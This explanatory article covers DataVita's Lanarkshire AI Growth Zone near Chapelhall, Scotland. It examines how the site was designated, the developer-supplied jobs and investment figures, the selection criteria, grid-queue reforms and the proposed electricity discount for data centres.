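# The Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone: DataVita's data centre site in North Lanarkshire, Scotland

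## What was announced in January 2026, and by whom

The Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone is a planned group of data centres, with wind and solar farms to help power them, around Chapelhall, a village near Airdrie in North Lanarkshire, Scotland. The developer is DataVita, a Scottish data centre company. On 29 January 2026 the UK government named the site an AI Growth Zone, its term for a place it has selected for help in building large AI data centres. Lanarkshire became the fifth zone in the UK and the first in Scotland. DataVita keeps the status only while the site meets agreed milestones, and it still needs planning permission for what it builds.

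Several accounts of the announcement came out on the same day. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then ran the programme, issued a press release, the UK government's *More than 3,400 jobs and targeted support for local communities*. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, informed MPs in a written statement, the UK Parliament's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone Designation and Delivery Update* (2026). DataVita's own account reached the trade press through articles such as Scottish Construction Now's *DataVita’s North Lanarkshire site named UK AI Growth Zone*, and North Lanarkshire Council published a statement, *Plans welcomed for North Lanarkshire* (2026). The headline numbers are the same in all of these, but the accounts differ on what some of the numbers measure.

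### Data centres, megawatts and megawatt-hours

A data centre is a building full of computers that people use remotely over a network. Sifted, in *UK government announces grand AI plan with infrastructure investment taking centre stage* (2025), described AI data centres as "huge warehouse-like facilities". Their computers contain graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Training an AI model and running it for users both require this. GPUs use a lot of electricity in a small space, and nearly all of it turns into heat that the cooling system has to remove.

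Developers usually state the size of a data centre in megawatts (MW), a unit of power, rather than floor area. Two buildings with the same floor area can hold very different amounts of computing, and the electricity supply limits how much each can run. The government wanted each AI Growth Zone to reach at least 500 MW, which Computer Weekly equated with the power needs of roughly two million homes.

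Some of that power would run cooling and other services rather than computers. Power usage effectiveness is the ratio of all the electricity a data centre uses to the part that goes to its computers. DataVita expects a ratio of 1.15, Scottish Construction Now reported, so every 100 MW of computing would need another 15 MW for these services. It is a little unclear whether the 500 MW in the announcement includes them. Narayan wrote of "up to 500MW of compute", which sounds like the computers alone and would put the whole site at up to 575 MW. DataVita wrote of 500 MW of data centre capacity. If that is the total, about 435 MW remains for the computers.

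A megawatt (MW) measures how fast energy is supplied or used, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy that one megawatt delivers in one hour. A 500 MW site running constantly at full power uses 500 MWh every hour and 4.38 million MWh in a year. Large users pay by the MWh, so each £1 increase in the price per MWh costs a site of that size about £4.4 million a year. A generator's rating in megawatts is its maximum output, which a wind or solar farm reaches only some of the time, so a gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) of turbines and panels will not supply a gigawatt around the clock.

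Electricity can reach a data centre by two routes. A grid connection is an agreed right to draw a stated amount of power from the public network, starting on a stated date. In Great Britain, a developer signs the agreement with NESO, the National Energy System Operator. Large projects must queue, and NESO's entries for other Scottish projects list 300 MW at Denny in 2028 and 200 MW at Currie in 2033. In a November 2025 policy paper, the UK government called the connection system "vastly oversubscribed".

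The other route is a private wire, a cable that runs directly from a generator to a customer without using the public grid. The Lanarkshire plan has both. *Scotland's first AI Growth Zone announced*, by the law firm CMS, described private wires to wind and solar parks alongside power from the grid. A site that depends on wind and sun needs another supply on a still night, and a grid connection also lets it sell surplus power. How much of the power will come from the company's own wind and solar farms is disputed.

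### The site and the parties

DataVita already runs a data centre on York Road in Chapelhall, which the market analysts DC Byte list as its headquarters address. The site is east of Glasgow, near the M8 motorway to Edinburgh, according to Scottish Financial Review's *DataVita AI Zone aims for £8bn investment, 3,400 jobs* (2026). Narayan stated that it covers 9,000 acres, or about 36 square kilometres. That is far more than 500 MW of data centres could need, so the figure presumably includes land for wind and solar farms. The government has raised the idea of heating the nearby University Hospital Monklands with waste heat from the computers, but only as something to explore once the site is fully running.

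DataVita has operated the Chapelhall building since 2016. It bought the building from a syndicate of private investors in 2021, with £45 million from its parent, HFD Group, a deal covered in Data Centre Solutions' *DataVita acquires Fortis data centre in major deal*. FinTech Scotland describes HFD as a Scottish-owned family business. Until now, DataVita has hosted computers and data for other organisations, a much smaller undertaking than a 500 MW AI campus. The Scottish National Investment Bank, a public investor in the project, lists central government, local authorities and universities among DataVita's customers.

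The large outside company in the announcement is CoreWeave, an AI cloud company from Livingston, New Jersey, which rents out GPU computing to other firms. CoreWeave and DataVita had already announced a £1.5 billion partnership in September 2025, during the US state visit, as FutureScot's *US hyperscaler to work with Scotland’s DataVita* and Scottish Financial Review's *DataVita, CoreWeave in £1.5bn Scottish AI investment* (2025) reported. The January press release presented the same sum as part of the zone. DataVita had found this major customer four months before ministers gave the site its new status, so the status did not bring about the deal.

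Three public authorities are involved in the project because the UK divides the relevant powers between London and Edinburgh. Electricity policy, including the rules of the grid and the electricity market, is "reserved" to the UK government, while planning, skills and most economic development are "devolved" to the Scottish Parliament and Government. UK ministers can therefore move a Scottish zone up the queue for a grid connection, but they cannot speed up its planning permission by changing English planning rules. In their November 2025 package, the grid measures applied across Great Britain, while the UK Parliament record of the written statement describes the planning changes as reforms "in England".

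North Lanarkshire Council is the local planning authority. Its leader, Jim Logue, welcomed the zone as potentially "truly transformative", and the council said in the same statement that the proposals would go through the full statutory planning process. Richard Lochhead, then the Scottish Government's business minister, said that the government and its enterprise agencies had worked closely with prospective Scottish sites throughout the bidding and had strengthened their proposals. The council and the Scottish Government also appear to be clients of the developer, DataVita, which shows their logos on its homepage among those of organisations that it says trust it.

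### The figures and where they came from

Five figures have been used to describe the project since the announcement. The government stated in a note at the foot of its press release that DataVita had supplied the jobs and investment figures "as part of their proposals to develop the site".

| Figure | What it measures | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| £8.2 billion | Private investment | DataVita, according to the UK government |
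| 500 MW | Data centre capacity | DataVita; "up to 500MW" in the minister's statement |
| Over 1 GW | Wind, solar and battery storage on private wires | DataVita; in neither government document |
| More than 3,400 jobs | About 800 in AI and data centre operation, the rest in construction | DataVita, according to the UK government |
| Up to £543 million | Community fund, over 15 years | DataVita; repeated by the government |

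All five numbers come from the developer, DataVita. That is normal for a project at this stage, since nobody else is able to make the estimates, but the official versions sometimes sound firmer than the original. The government's summary listed the £8.2 billion as "committed". Narayan told Parliament that the zone "will crowd in" the money, meaning that public support would attract private investors. DataVita, which produced the number, was only "aiming to secure" the money, according to Scottish Financial Review. The announcement included far less direct public money, which Kirsty McNeill, a minister in the UK government's Scotland Office, put at £5 million.

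The description of the community fund changed in a similar way. The press release puts the fund at "up to" £543 million, which DataVita is to raise as data centre capacity comes online, so a smaller or slower campus would mean a smaller fund. In the minister's statement, this became £540 million "committed over 15 years".

DataVita described data centres that would use 500 MW of electricity and more than 1 GW of renewable capacity to supply them. The official press release confusingly presents the 500 MW as generation, saying that DataVita plans "the generation of more than 500MW of on-site power" within four years. The renewable figure includes batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it, and DataVita did not give separate figures for batteries, wind and solar.

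The council added a sixth figure of up to 7,000 jobs in the wider area, on top of the direct ones, "subject to planning permission". It did not explain the basis for this estimate. The original five figures were still in use in August 2026, when DataVita secured a £300 million loan package. The UK government's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* repeated the figures of more than 3,400 jobs and a £543 million fund, and Stephen Flynn, the Scottish Government's economy secretary, again cited more than £8 billion of private investment.

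### From the Action Plan to five zones

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), an independent report led by the technology investor Matt Clifford, first recommended AI Growth Zones. DSIT presented it to Parliament on 13 January 2025. In the government's response that month, ministers adopted the idea and defined the zones as areas "with enhanced access to power and support for planning approvals". They chose Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as the first zone. According to Computer Weekly, they hoped a private partner would start with 100 MW there and grow to 500 MW.

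In February 2025 the UK government asked energy companies and data centre developers to propose sites for the remaining zones, and said it already had interest in sites in Scotland, Wales and the north of England. It announced a zone in the North East of England in September 2025, with sites at Blyth and Cobalt Park. On 13 November it announced the North Wales zone in *AI Growth Zones to create thousands of jobs*, with land on Anglesey and at Trawsfynydd and a forecast of 3,450 jobs. North Wales was still looking for an investment partner that day. Lanarkshire was further along when it was announced, as CoreWeave had already signed up. South Wales is also one of the five zones.

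With Lanarkshire on the list, the government claimed up to 15,000 jobs and at least £28.2 billion of private investment for the whole programme. The investment total is hard to reconcile with the figures for individual zones. Subtracting Lanarkshire's £8.2 billion leaves £20 billion for the other four, yet the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, in *Scotland’s first AI growth zone*, described the North East zone alone as a £30 billion initiative. The pseudonymous writer EuropeanPowell (2026), in *Zoned by the Applicants*, gave the government's figure for the North East as up to £20 billion. If the total includes that amount, nothing is left for Oxfordshire and the two Welsh zones.

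The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption made a freedom of information request about the North East zone's £20 billion investment figure. According to EuropeanPowell, DSIT replied that the sum was an estimate of the additional investment needed to make use of the site's electricity supply. No investor had committed the money. EuropeanPowell is not neutral, having advised on the group's report, *Zoned Out*. The reply doesn't prove that DataVita calculated its £8.2 billion in the same way, but it is a good reason to read every investment figure in the programme as a forecast until somebody signs a contract. *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?*, a September 2026 overview by Dods Political Intelligence, similarly treats the totals as commitments and forecasts more than working capacity.

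Responsibility for the programme has since changed. The Star's *Datavita gets US$406mil DC financing* (2026) reported that doubts about the programme's future arose in April 2026, when OpenAI said it was pulling back from Stargate UK, its British data centre project, and again when Keir Starmer left office as prime minister. Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT in July. AI strategy moved to the centre of government, under a new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that AI growth, investment and infrastructure went to the business department under Jonathan Reynolds. Narayan kept the AI brief and now works across both. In September Dods Political Intelligence still counted five zones, and the government had not publicly confirmed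 which department would house the unit responsible for delivering them.

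## How a site qualifies as an AI Growth Zone, and how this one was chosen

DSIT opened formal applications for AI Growth Zones on 30 April 2025. The UK government reported that day that an earlier call for sites, in February, had drawn more than 200 responses. Regional and local authorities anywhere in the UK could apply, as could data centre developers and energy firms, so a company could put forward its own land. Anyone who wanted a decision that summer had to apply by the end of May. After that, DSIT kept the process open with no closing date, according to the UK government's *AI Growth Zones (open for applications)* (2025), and unsuccessful applicants could reapply. DSIT could therefore name Lanarkshire whenever ministers were satisfied with it, without the site having to beat every other in a single contest.

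The criteria are in the UK government's application guidance, *AI Growth Zones* (2025), which DSIT updated on 13 June 2025. Some are minimum requirements for every site. Others are optional, but sites that meet them "will be viewed favourably".

| Criterion | Minimum requirement | Viewed favourably |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 500 MW by 2030 | More than 500 MW; an area with little grid congestion |
| Water | Enough for 500 MW of AI infrastructure | None listed |
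| Land | 100 acres available for construction by 2028 | More land, with room to expand |
| Planning | Permission, or a robust plan to get full consent by 2028 | None listed |
| Digital connections | None | Strong fibre and mobile coverage |
| Delivery team | Initial proposals for the team and its methods | None listed |
| Local support | Evidence of support from the local authority | None listed |
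| Regional economy | None | Links with universities, research and AI businesses |
| Local benefits | None | Jobs, training, community investment, reuse of derelict land |
| Low-carbon energy | None | Nearby land suitable for generation and storage |

Applicants also had to list any help they needed from the government, the barrier it would remove and the time it would save.

Most of what ministers advertised in January 2026 belongs in the right-hand column. A site with no community fund, no wind farm and few permanent jobs could still meet every minimum. An applicant also doesn't have to show that it has a customer or the money to build, which helps explain how North Wales became a zone while it was still looking for an investment partner. The guidance gives no weights or scores, so an outsider can check a site against the minimums but cannot work out how DSIT would rank two that meet them.

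### Power by 2030

The power requirement is probably the hardest to meet. The law firm Slaughter and May expected the 500 MW threshold to reduce the number of contenders considerably. An applicant can meet it with a letter from NESO, National Grid or the relevant transmission operator, confirming a connection agreement or capacity reserved for the site. Alternatively, the applicant can propose a "credible behind-the-meter solution", meaning a supply on the customer's own side of the grid connection, such as a private wire from a wind farm. The applicant supports this with technical documents such as feasibility studies, outline agreements with suppliers and a timetable for permits.

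The application would show which route DataVita took, but the Scottish Government has refused to release its copy. DataVita's public plan fits the behind-the-meter route. Its website lists 800 MW of wind, more than 400 MW of solar and 2,400 MWh of battery storage, according to The Herald's *Secret talks ahead of planned Lanarkshire AI data centre*. The January press release promised more than 500 MW of on-site power within four years, which matches the criterion in size and date.

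Read literally, though, the test specifies "power capacity" but not how many hours a year the power must be available, so wind and solar farms might pass on their maximum output alone.

Narayan worded the test a little differently in October 2025, when he answered a parliamentary question about whether the government had formally agreed the criteria. He wrote that sites had to be capable of delivering at least 500 MW "for AI workloads" (republished as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). If he meant power for the computers alone, a campus that used 500 MW in total, including cooling, would not meet the test, but he may just have been writing loosely.

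The guidance also described the government's ability to speed up grid connections as "extremely limited". It described sites as "unlikely to be viable" if they relied mainly on ministers to bring their connection date forward considerably. Ministers announced new grid measures for the zones in November 2025, two months before DSIT named Lanarkshire, so the department may have judged the site's power supply more generously than the June guidance suggests.

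### Water, land and planning permission

An applicant needs written confirmation from the local water supplier, which should cover the volumes required and available, any new infrastructure and the delivery dates. The applicant should also provide a plan for waste water. There is little public information about water at the Lanarkshire site. The Scottish National Investment Bank mentions closed-loop cooling, which circulates the same water repeatedly. This should use much less water than evaporative cooling, but the applicant would still need the supplier's confirmation for the full 500 MW.

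The land requirement is easier to check. A site needs at least 100 acres (about 40 hectares) ready to build on by 2028. The applicant must show title deeds or equivalent proof of control, which Slaughter and May took to include an option, a contract giving the holder the right to acquire the land later. The 9,000-acre figure that Narayan gave to Parliament is 90 times the minimum.

The data centres would take up a small part of that. On 19 January 2026, ten days before the announcement, DataVita gave formal notice that it intended to seek planning permission for two sites. The Herald put their combined area at 212 hectares, about 520 acres. Action to Protect Rural Scotland (APRS), a countryside charity, put the two sites linked to the data centre buildings at 280 acres, according to Scottish Business News' *Planned £8.2 billion data centre campus faces scrutiny over environmental impact*.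 The two figures may use different boundaries, but both are well over the minimum.

The location of the rest of the 9,000 acres is much less clear. Kat Jones, the director of APRS, told The Herald that there had been little information even about how far the zone extends. DataVita's parent, HFD Group, also holds options on land in South Lanarkshire. The company said a later phase there was only a possibility, with no active work and no timetable. Room to expand counts in an applicant's favour, but it is not known whether DataVita mentioned this land in its application.

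The January notices also show that DataVita had only just begun the formal steps that come before a planning application for the two large sites. It therefore presumably relied on the guidance's alternative to existing permission, a "planning pathway document". This sets out how the local plan treats the land, what consultation has taken place, when the developer expects to apply and get a decision, and what could go wrong. A good deal could go wrong here, because both sites are mainly green belt, where planning policy restricts most building. Scottish Construction Now's *DataVita submits plans for third data centre at Chapelhall* reported that DataVita has also applied to the council for permission to build DV4, a third data centre at Chapelhall. Permission for one building would not necessarily satisfy the criterion, which concerns full consent for the site by 2028.

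### The delivery team and the council

The test for the delivery team is fairly light. The guidance allows applicants to submit "initial proposals" for the key people and their roles, subcontractors, staffing and plans for dealing with risk. DataVita could offer almost ten years of running the Chapelhall building, its September 2025 agreement with CoreWeave and the backing of HFD. The £300 million loan package came almost seven months after the announcement, so it cannot have counted towards selection.

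To show local support, an applicant needs letters from the local authority and evidence that it has talked to local stakeholders, but it does not have to show that residents agree. The guidance's examples of stakeholders are local enterprise partnerships and development corporations, which deal with business and building.

North Lanarkshire Council's leader welcomed the zone on the day of the announcement, and the application presumably included a letter from the council. There is little sign that the most senior people at DSIT looked into that support themselves. EuropeanPowell, summarising the Spotlight on Corruption report *Zoned Out*, wrote that, outside the formal application, there is no record of contact before designation between the council and DSIT's ministers or its top civil servants (the permanent secretary and directors general). More junior officials usually do the detailed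 work on a bid, and they could have spoken to the council often without appearing in these records.

Spotlight on Corruption found no independent consultation with local communities at any of the selected zones. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, met the Chapelhall Community Development Group on 29 January, but that was the day she announced the Lanarkshire zone.

### What else helped the application

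Lanarkshire looks strongest on energy and the grid. The government's press release described nearby land as ripe for wind and solar development. According to CMS, the site is north of the main bottlenecks between the Scottish and English networks, so a large new customer there could use electricity that the lines south cannot always carry. Fibre is unlikely to have been a problem, since DataVita already runs a data centre in the village.

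For the regional economy, DataVita offered an innovation park for AI companies, and the press release mentioned "strong links with universities" without naming any. In August 2026, the UK government announced that the computer maker Dell had agreed to set up a Scottish base at the park. This strengthens the case for the zone, but it came too late to influence the choice.

The evidence on local benefits is weaker. Applicants could submit forecasts of the jobs they would create, and the government's press release credited the figure of 3,400 jobs to DataVita. EuropeanPowell, however, reports that DSIT admitted in a response to APRS that it had scaled the number down from a jobs figure for the North East zone. If that is right, the figure is poor evidence for choosing Lanarkshire, because it was not based on the plans for this site. The guidance also favours projects that regenerate brownfield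 (previously developed) land. Lanarkshire has plenty of old industrial land, but the two sites in the January notices are mostly green belt.

### How the choice was made

Before DSIT named a Scottish zone, the AI minister had said that Scotland would get at least one in the new year, according to CMS. DSIT's announcement did not compare the chosen site with others in Scotland, so the best evidence about the selection comes from freedom of information requests.

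In April 2026 someone asked the Scottish Government for the application, any supporting documents and a list of its meetings with DataVita and CoreWeave. The reply, published in July as *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Growth Zone correspondence* (2026), confirmed that the government held the application and had received it from "a third party". The government withheld the application as commercially sensitive because it contained confidential assumptions about a live project, and because investment and commercial negotiations were still going on. It considered the public interest in releasing the application but decided that the case for withholding it was stronger.

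The Scottish Government released its own due diligence, the checks an organisation makes before it backs a project, with some passages blacked out. Those passages concern other proposed sites, so the government had looked at more than one. It drafted the document "to support an AI Growth Zone bid", which makes it less useful as an independent test of whether the site met the criteria.

The list of meetings is short:

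- In December 2025 the Scottish Government met DataVita and CoreWeave for an "introductory discussion" of the proposal. It released a briefing and a note of the meeting.
- On 13 March 2026 it met DataVita and North Lanarkshire Council for an informal update. It holds no formal agenda or minutes.
- On 15 May 2026 the same three parties met for another informal update, again with no formal agenda or minutes.

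Only the December meeting took place before the announcement, at most two months earlier. That is hard to reconcile with Richard Lochhead's account that his government and its enterprise agencies worked closely with prospective sites throughout the bidding. The agencies may have done most of this work, and the list would not necessarily include their meetings because the request covered meetings with the Scottish Government.

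A second request concerned contact between the Scottish Government and DSIT's ministers and most senior officials about the choice of North Lanarkshire. In its reply, *Discussions about the selection of North Lanarkshire as an AI Growth Zone* (2026), the Scottish Government released the relevant papers, withholding only personal information about some civil servants. Unlike the council, it therefore seems to have had some contact with DSIT's ministers or most senior officials about the selection.

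DataVita knew the likely result before the public did. On 20 January a board member of NatureScot, Scotland's nature agency, emailed its chair and chief executive on the developers' behalf. He called the matter "highly confidential" and wrote that the developers expected the site to become Scotland's first AI Growth Zone on 29 January. A local conservation group obtained the email, and The Herald reported it. DataVita had lodged its planning notices the day before the email, so the decision was close to final before residents had any real chance to respond to the plans for the two sites. HFD replied that it had begun the statutory public process before the announcement, and that any responsible developer should talk to NatureScot early.

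### The conditions attached to the status

The site can lose its AI Growth Zone status. According to the notes to the UK government's January press release, the status depends on "delivery against agreed milestones", compliance with legal and regulatory requirements, and continuing to meet the agreed criteria. The compliance condition presumably covers planning permission, so a refusal could threaten the status as well as the buildings.

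The press release did not list the milestones, name who would check them, or specify whether DataVita would lose the status or only get a new timetable if it missed one. Within DSIT, checking the milestones would have been the job of the AI Growth Zone Delivery Unit. Addleshaw Goddard described plans for one team in the unit to find sites and investors and another to make sure that developers built the zones on time and to scope. It is unclear who runs the unit now that DSIT has been broken up.

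Nobody outside the government and the project can tell whether DataVita is on track without seeing its milestones. The nearest public substitute is the application guidance, which sets deadlines of 2028 for construction-ready land and full planning consent, and 2030 for 500 MW of power. DataVita's own milestones may be stricter or looser.

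## What the status gives the site: grid access, cheaper electricity and official help

DSIT's policy paper *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) promised the zones quicker grid connections, cheaper electricity, easier planning and a team of officials to work with. It estimated that the package would bring power to a site up to five years sooner and save a 500 MW data centre up to £80 million a year on electricity. Most of the promises were to change rules, and those changes still needed consultations, legislation or both. Some of the promises apply only in England.

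### Moving up the grid queue

Requests for grid connections from large electricity users rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to *UK energy regulator demands guarantees to stem ‘speculative’ data centers* (Bambridge, 2026). Ofgem, the energy regulator, attributed at least 80 GW of this to data centres. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026), a newsletter for contractors, cites a lower figure from Ofgem's consultation document: about 73 GW from some 315 projects, compared with roughly 2 GW of data centres already connected. Forty of those projects want 500 MW or more, so Lanarkshire's size alone does not make it special.

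Developers of close to 30 data centre projects in Scotland are seeking a combined 9.7 GW or so of grid capacity, according to Modern Scot's *Scottish Data Centres Are Seeking 9.7GW of Grid Capacity* (2026). That is more than twice the country's peak winter demand, which the campaign group Foxglove put at 4 GW in *Data centres planned for Scotland could use three quarters of country’s current* (2025).

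Many of these data centres will never be built. Joining the queue has cost little, and a stalled project can hold up the ones behind it. NESO now confirms a connection only for projects that can show they are ready, for example through land rights or progress on planning. It has had no power to move a data centre up the queue on the grounds that ministers consider it important. DSIT wanted to change that, and the UK Government's consultation *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (March 2026) set out how.

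Reallocation is the simpler of the two main mechanisms. When a project leaves the queue, NESO would offer the capacity it had booked first to projects on a government list, which would include the AI Growth Zones. The government expects this to do the most for connections before 2030. How much it helps Lanarkshire depends on which projects leave and where they are, since spare capacity on a distant part of the network can't be used in Chapelhall.

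With a reservation, NESO would hold capacity at a particular connection point and a place in the queue for a listed project. CMS explained in *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025) that NESO could do this before the project was ready for a firm offer. That could matter a good deal to DataVita, which had only begun the planning process for its two large sites when it received zone status. Without a reservation, a better prepared rival could take the capacity while DataVita waited for a planning decision.

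NESO also plans to handle new applications in batches, probably twice a year, and would give listed projects priority when it designs the network for each batch.

The Planning and Infrastructure Act, which became law on 18 December 2025, already provides the legal basis for this. It allows ministers and Ofgem to rewrite the licences, codes and agreements that govern grid connections, and allows ministers to designate a strategic plan containing the list. These powers cover all of Great Britain and do not need the Scottish Government's consent.

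The priority has limits. NESO and the network companies must "have regard to" the plan, a weaker duty than having to follow it, and NESO must still protect the security of supply. The changes would also apply first to the high-voltage transmission network. A 500 MW campus would normally connect there, but a smaller early building might use the local distribution network, for which the government had not yet settled the rules.

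### Building the lines, and help from engineers

Even a developer at the front of the queue may have to wait for a network company to build a line or substation. DSIT therefore proposed letting zone developers build their own high-voltage equipment where this would be faster. The developer would then either hand the equipment to the network company to run ("build and transfer") or keep it and run it themselves ("build and operate").

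Developers can already build the last stretch of their own connection, up to two kilometres, but the network company must then take it over. CMS knew of no company that the government had exempted from the licence needed to own transmission lines on land. In February 2026 self-build was still one of several "potential reforms on the table", according to WiredGov's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms*. The March consultation described it as work in progress.

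The Connections Accelerator Service is the part of the grid package that has started, with a pilot launched in December 2025. It brings together government departments, Ofgem, NESO and the network companies to look for quicker ways to connect important projects. In *National Grid*, the energy minister, Michael Shanks (2026), promised that every designated zone would get the service's help. It also supports manufacturers, prisons and hospitals.

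It does not guarantee an earlier date either. What it can do is explore a less demanding kind of connection:

- A non-firm connection lets the network operator cut the supply when the network is under strain.
- A ramped connection starts small and grows in stages.
- A profiled connection has different limits at different times.

These might suit DataVita better than most, because it plans to build in phases and have its own generators and batteries. The government is also considering making some flexibility compulsory for very large users. If it does, the Lanarkshire site could have to accept occasional cuts in its grid supply as a condition of connecting.

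### The price of a shorter queue

Reallocation only works if other projects leave, so Ofgem wants to make staying expensive. In July 2026 it proposed a commitment fee for data centres of between £237,500 and £712,500 per MW, according to a Reuters story that the Bulgarian site publics.bg carried as *Великобритания затяга правилата за присъединяване на центрове за данни към електрическата мрежа* (2026). A developer would get the money back when its data centre connected and lose it if it dropped out.

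For 500 MW, that would be between £119 million and £356 million. The upper figure is more than DataVita's £300 million loan package. The government intended the new requirements to cover data centres that already have connection agreements as well as new applicants. Unless Ofgem exempts the zones or lets developers pay in stages, DataVita would need a lot of money early. DataVita should still gain overall if the fee makes projects with no customer or finance withdraw, because the zones would have priority for the capacity this frees.

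None of this appears to have been in force by late 2026. The UK Government's March consultation, *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand*, closed on 15 April, and the government was still analysing responses at the end of May, according to its web page. On 20 November Anthony at GridteamAI still described Ofgem's fee as a proposal. Ministers had planned to introduce the priority rules in the same phase as the tougher entry requirements, so these rules had probably not taken effect either.

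A place near the front of the queue would not guarantee a connection date. NESO cut the queue for all kinds of project from more than 700 GW to 283 GW. Of the 340 projects furthest along, which had protected dates, 210 faced a change to the date or the connection point, according to *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* by Anthony at GridteamAI (2026). A site can also lose its customer because of delays. Microsoft pulled out of a large British data centre deal after the expected power date reportedly slipped into the 2030s, according to Modern Scot's *Microsoft Quits UK Data Centre Over Grid Delays* (2026).

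### Why a data centre in Scotland can save the system money

The price discount stems from Great Britain's single wholesale electricity price, which lets a wind farm in the Highlands sell power to a buyer in London even when the lines between them are full. When this happens, NESO pays Scottish wind farms to stop generating, as DataCentreNews UK described in *Scotland to cut grid costs for AI data centres* (2025). It also pays power stations south of the bottleneck, often gas-fired ones, to make up the difference. Customers cover these payments, known as constraint costs, through their bills.

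Suppose, using invented numbers, that on a windy night Scottish generators can produce 10 GW, Scotland uses 3 GW and the lines south can carry 6 GW. The remaining 1 GW can't be used, so NESO pays for 1 GW of generation to switch off in Scotland and 1 GW to switch on in England. A 500 MW data centre in Lanarkshire, north of the bottleneck, would cut the surplus to 500 MW, so NESO would have to buy only half as much of each.

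On a still night, Scotland has no surplus wind power, so the same data centre saves nothing and other power stations must generate another 500 MW. Data centres run day and night, so a fair discount has to reflect the average saving per MWh over a whole year, which is much smaller than the saving on a windy night. DSIT offered up to £24/MWh in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East of England, but its paper doesn't show how it calculated these figures. The order makes sense, though, because Scotland is behind more of the grid's bottlenecks.

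The data centre would be exempt from part of what large users normally contribute to the electricity system. A typical bill includes levies for government energy policies and network charges, as well as the cost of the electricity itself. DSIT described the scheme as a way to "recycle" the savings, but no money would pass directly from the savings to the data centre. The exemption would reduce the income from bills, while the savings would come separately, through lower constraint costs. Other customers would be no worse off only if the savings were at least as large as the lost income.

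Octopus Energy, a large supplier, argued in evidence to a parliamentary committee that discounts for Scottish data centres imitate the results of zonal pricing "without truly realising the benefits". Under zonal pricing, which the government has rejected, electricity would be cheaper in regions with a surplus and more expensive in regions with a shortage. That would encourage a data centre to use more electricity on windy nights and less on still ones, which a flat £24 discount does not do.

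### What £24 per MWh is worth

A 500 MW site running at full power would use 4.38 million MWh a year, so a discount of £24/MWh would be worth about £105 million. DSIT's figure is £80 million, and the department did not explain the difference. It may have assumed the full £24 discount but an average load of about 76%, which would use 3.33 million MWh a year. That is plausible, since computers are not always busy and operators keep some capacity spare. DSIT may instead have expected an average discount of about £18/MWh on a site running at full power.

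The discount would apply only to power from the grid, as CMS pointed out when it applied the scheme to Lanarkshire, so each MWh that DataVita takes from its own wind and solar farms over a private wire would reduce the total discount.

| Share of electricity from the grid | Yearly discount at full load | Yearly discount at 76% load |
|---|---|---|
| All | £105 million | £80 million |
| Half | £53 million | £40 million |
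| A quarter | £26 million | £20 million |

This would not necessarily leave DataVita worse off, because power supplied over a private wire generally avoids many of the same levies and network charges. But DataVita cannot get the full benefit of both the £80 million saving and the plan for more than 1 GW of private-wire renewables and batteries.

The discount is due to start in April 2027, "subject to legislative timetables", with a review in 2030. The zone guidance requires 500 MW of power only by 2030, so the Lanarkshire site may reach full size just as ministers decide whether to continue the discount. Until then the site would save less, at about £21 million a year for each 100 MW running constantly on grid power.

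The saving behind the discount should also shrink if the network improves, and the discount should fall too if it really does match the saving. In the UK Government's *Reformed National Pricing (RNP) delivery plan*, ministers expected up to £70 billion of investment in the transmission network to help lower constraint costs. Octopus Energy warned that important north–south links had already stalled, which would keep those costs high for longer. Either way, DataVita would be unwise to count on £24 for the life of a building it expects to run for decades.

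### Do other customers pay for it?

DSIT wrote in November 2025 that there would be "no additional cost for other electricity billpayers". Eight days later, in *Data Centres*, Shanks (2025) was more cautious. He told MPs that the scheme would include cost controls to "minimise the risk" that any gap between the support and the constraint savings would appear on consumer bills, thereby acknowledging that there could be a gap.

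Whether the discount costs other customers money depends on whether the data centre would have come to Scotland without it. If the data centre would otherwise have gone to southern England or abroad, the discount creates a new constraint saving, which the government can give to the data centre without making other customers worse off. If the data centre was coming to Scotland anyway, other customers would have kept that saving, so the discount costs them money even if their bills never visibly rise.

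DataVita's first phase seems likely to have gone ahead without the discount, since the CoreWeave partnership came two months before DSIT offered it. The discount is easier to justify for the rest of the 500 MW, which could still go elsewhere. A scheme that paid only for data centres that would not otherwise have come would be cheaper, but officials would have to identify them.

An article that the aggregator Briefly carried as *Brits to foot power bill for datacenters under UK AI plans* argued that if the government covered the discounts, people would pay through their taxes instead. That would be true of a Treasury subsidy, but DSIT planned to exempt data centres from charges.

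In *Labour government must rethink "shameful" discounts for data centres bills* (2026), the Scottish Greens objected that ministers were planning the discount while households faced a 26% rise in energy bills in January. They put the yearly bill of a 500 MW data centre at about £900 million, which would make an £80 million discount roughly 9%. The party also calculated that all the hyperscale (very large) data centres proposed in Scotland would have added £317 to a household's energy bills if they had already been running. That figure covers demand from every proposed site, so it doesn't measure the cost of the Lanarkshire discount.

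The government's answer, given by a minister in the House of Lords in April 2026, is that siting data centres near surplus or new electricity would make them "not a burden on the system but an addition to it" (Westminster Brief, *Data Centres*). This is reasonable for the first few hundred megawatts in Scotland, which can often use wind power that would otherwise go to waste. It is much less convincing for the 9.7 GW in the Scottish queue, which would use up the surplus on most nights and need a great deal of other generation on still nights. The discount per MWh should therefore fall as more data centres connect, but DSIT's paper has no rule for that beyond the 2030 review.

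### A discount still without rules

Ministers have been slow to turn the offer into a scheme. In November 2025 Shanks wrote that the design would "soon" go out to consultation. By January he was calling the scheme the "proposed AI Growth Zone Energy Support Scheme" in *Renewable Energy* (2026). On 27 April he was still writing, in *Energy* (2026), that the Department for Business and Trade "will consult" on the options. The week before, Narayan had confirmed in a written answer for the UK government that energy pricing had not changed since the North East zone was announced.

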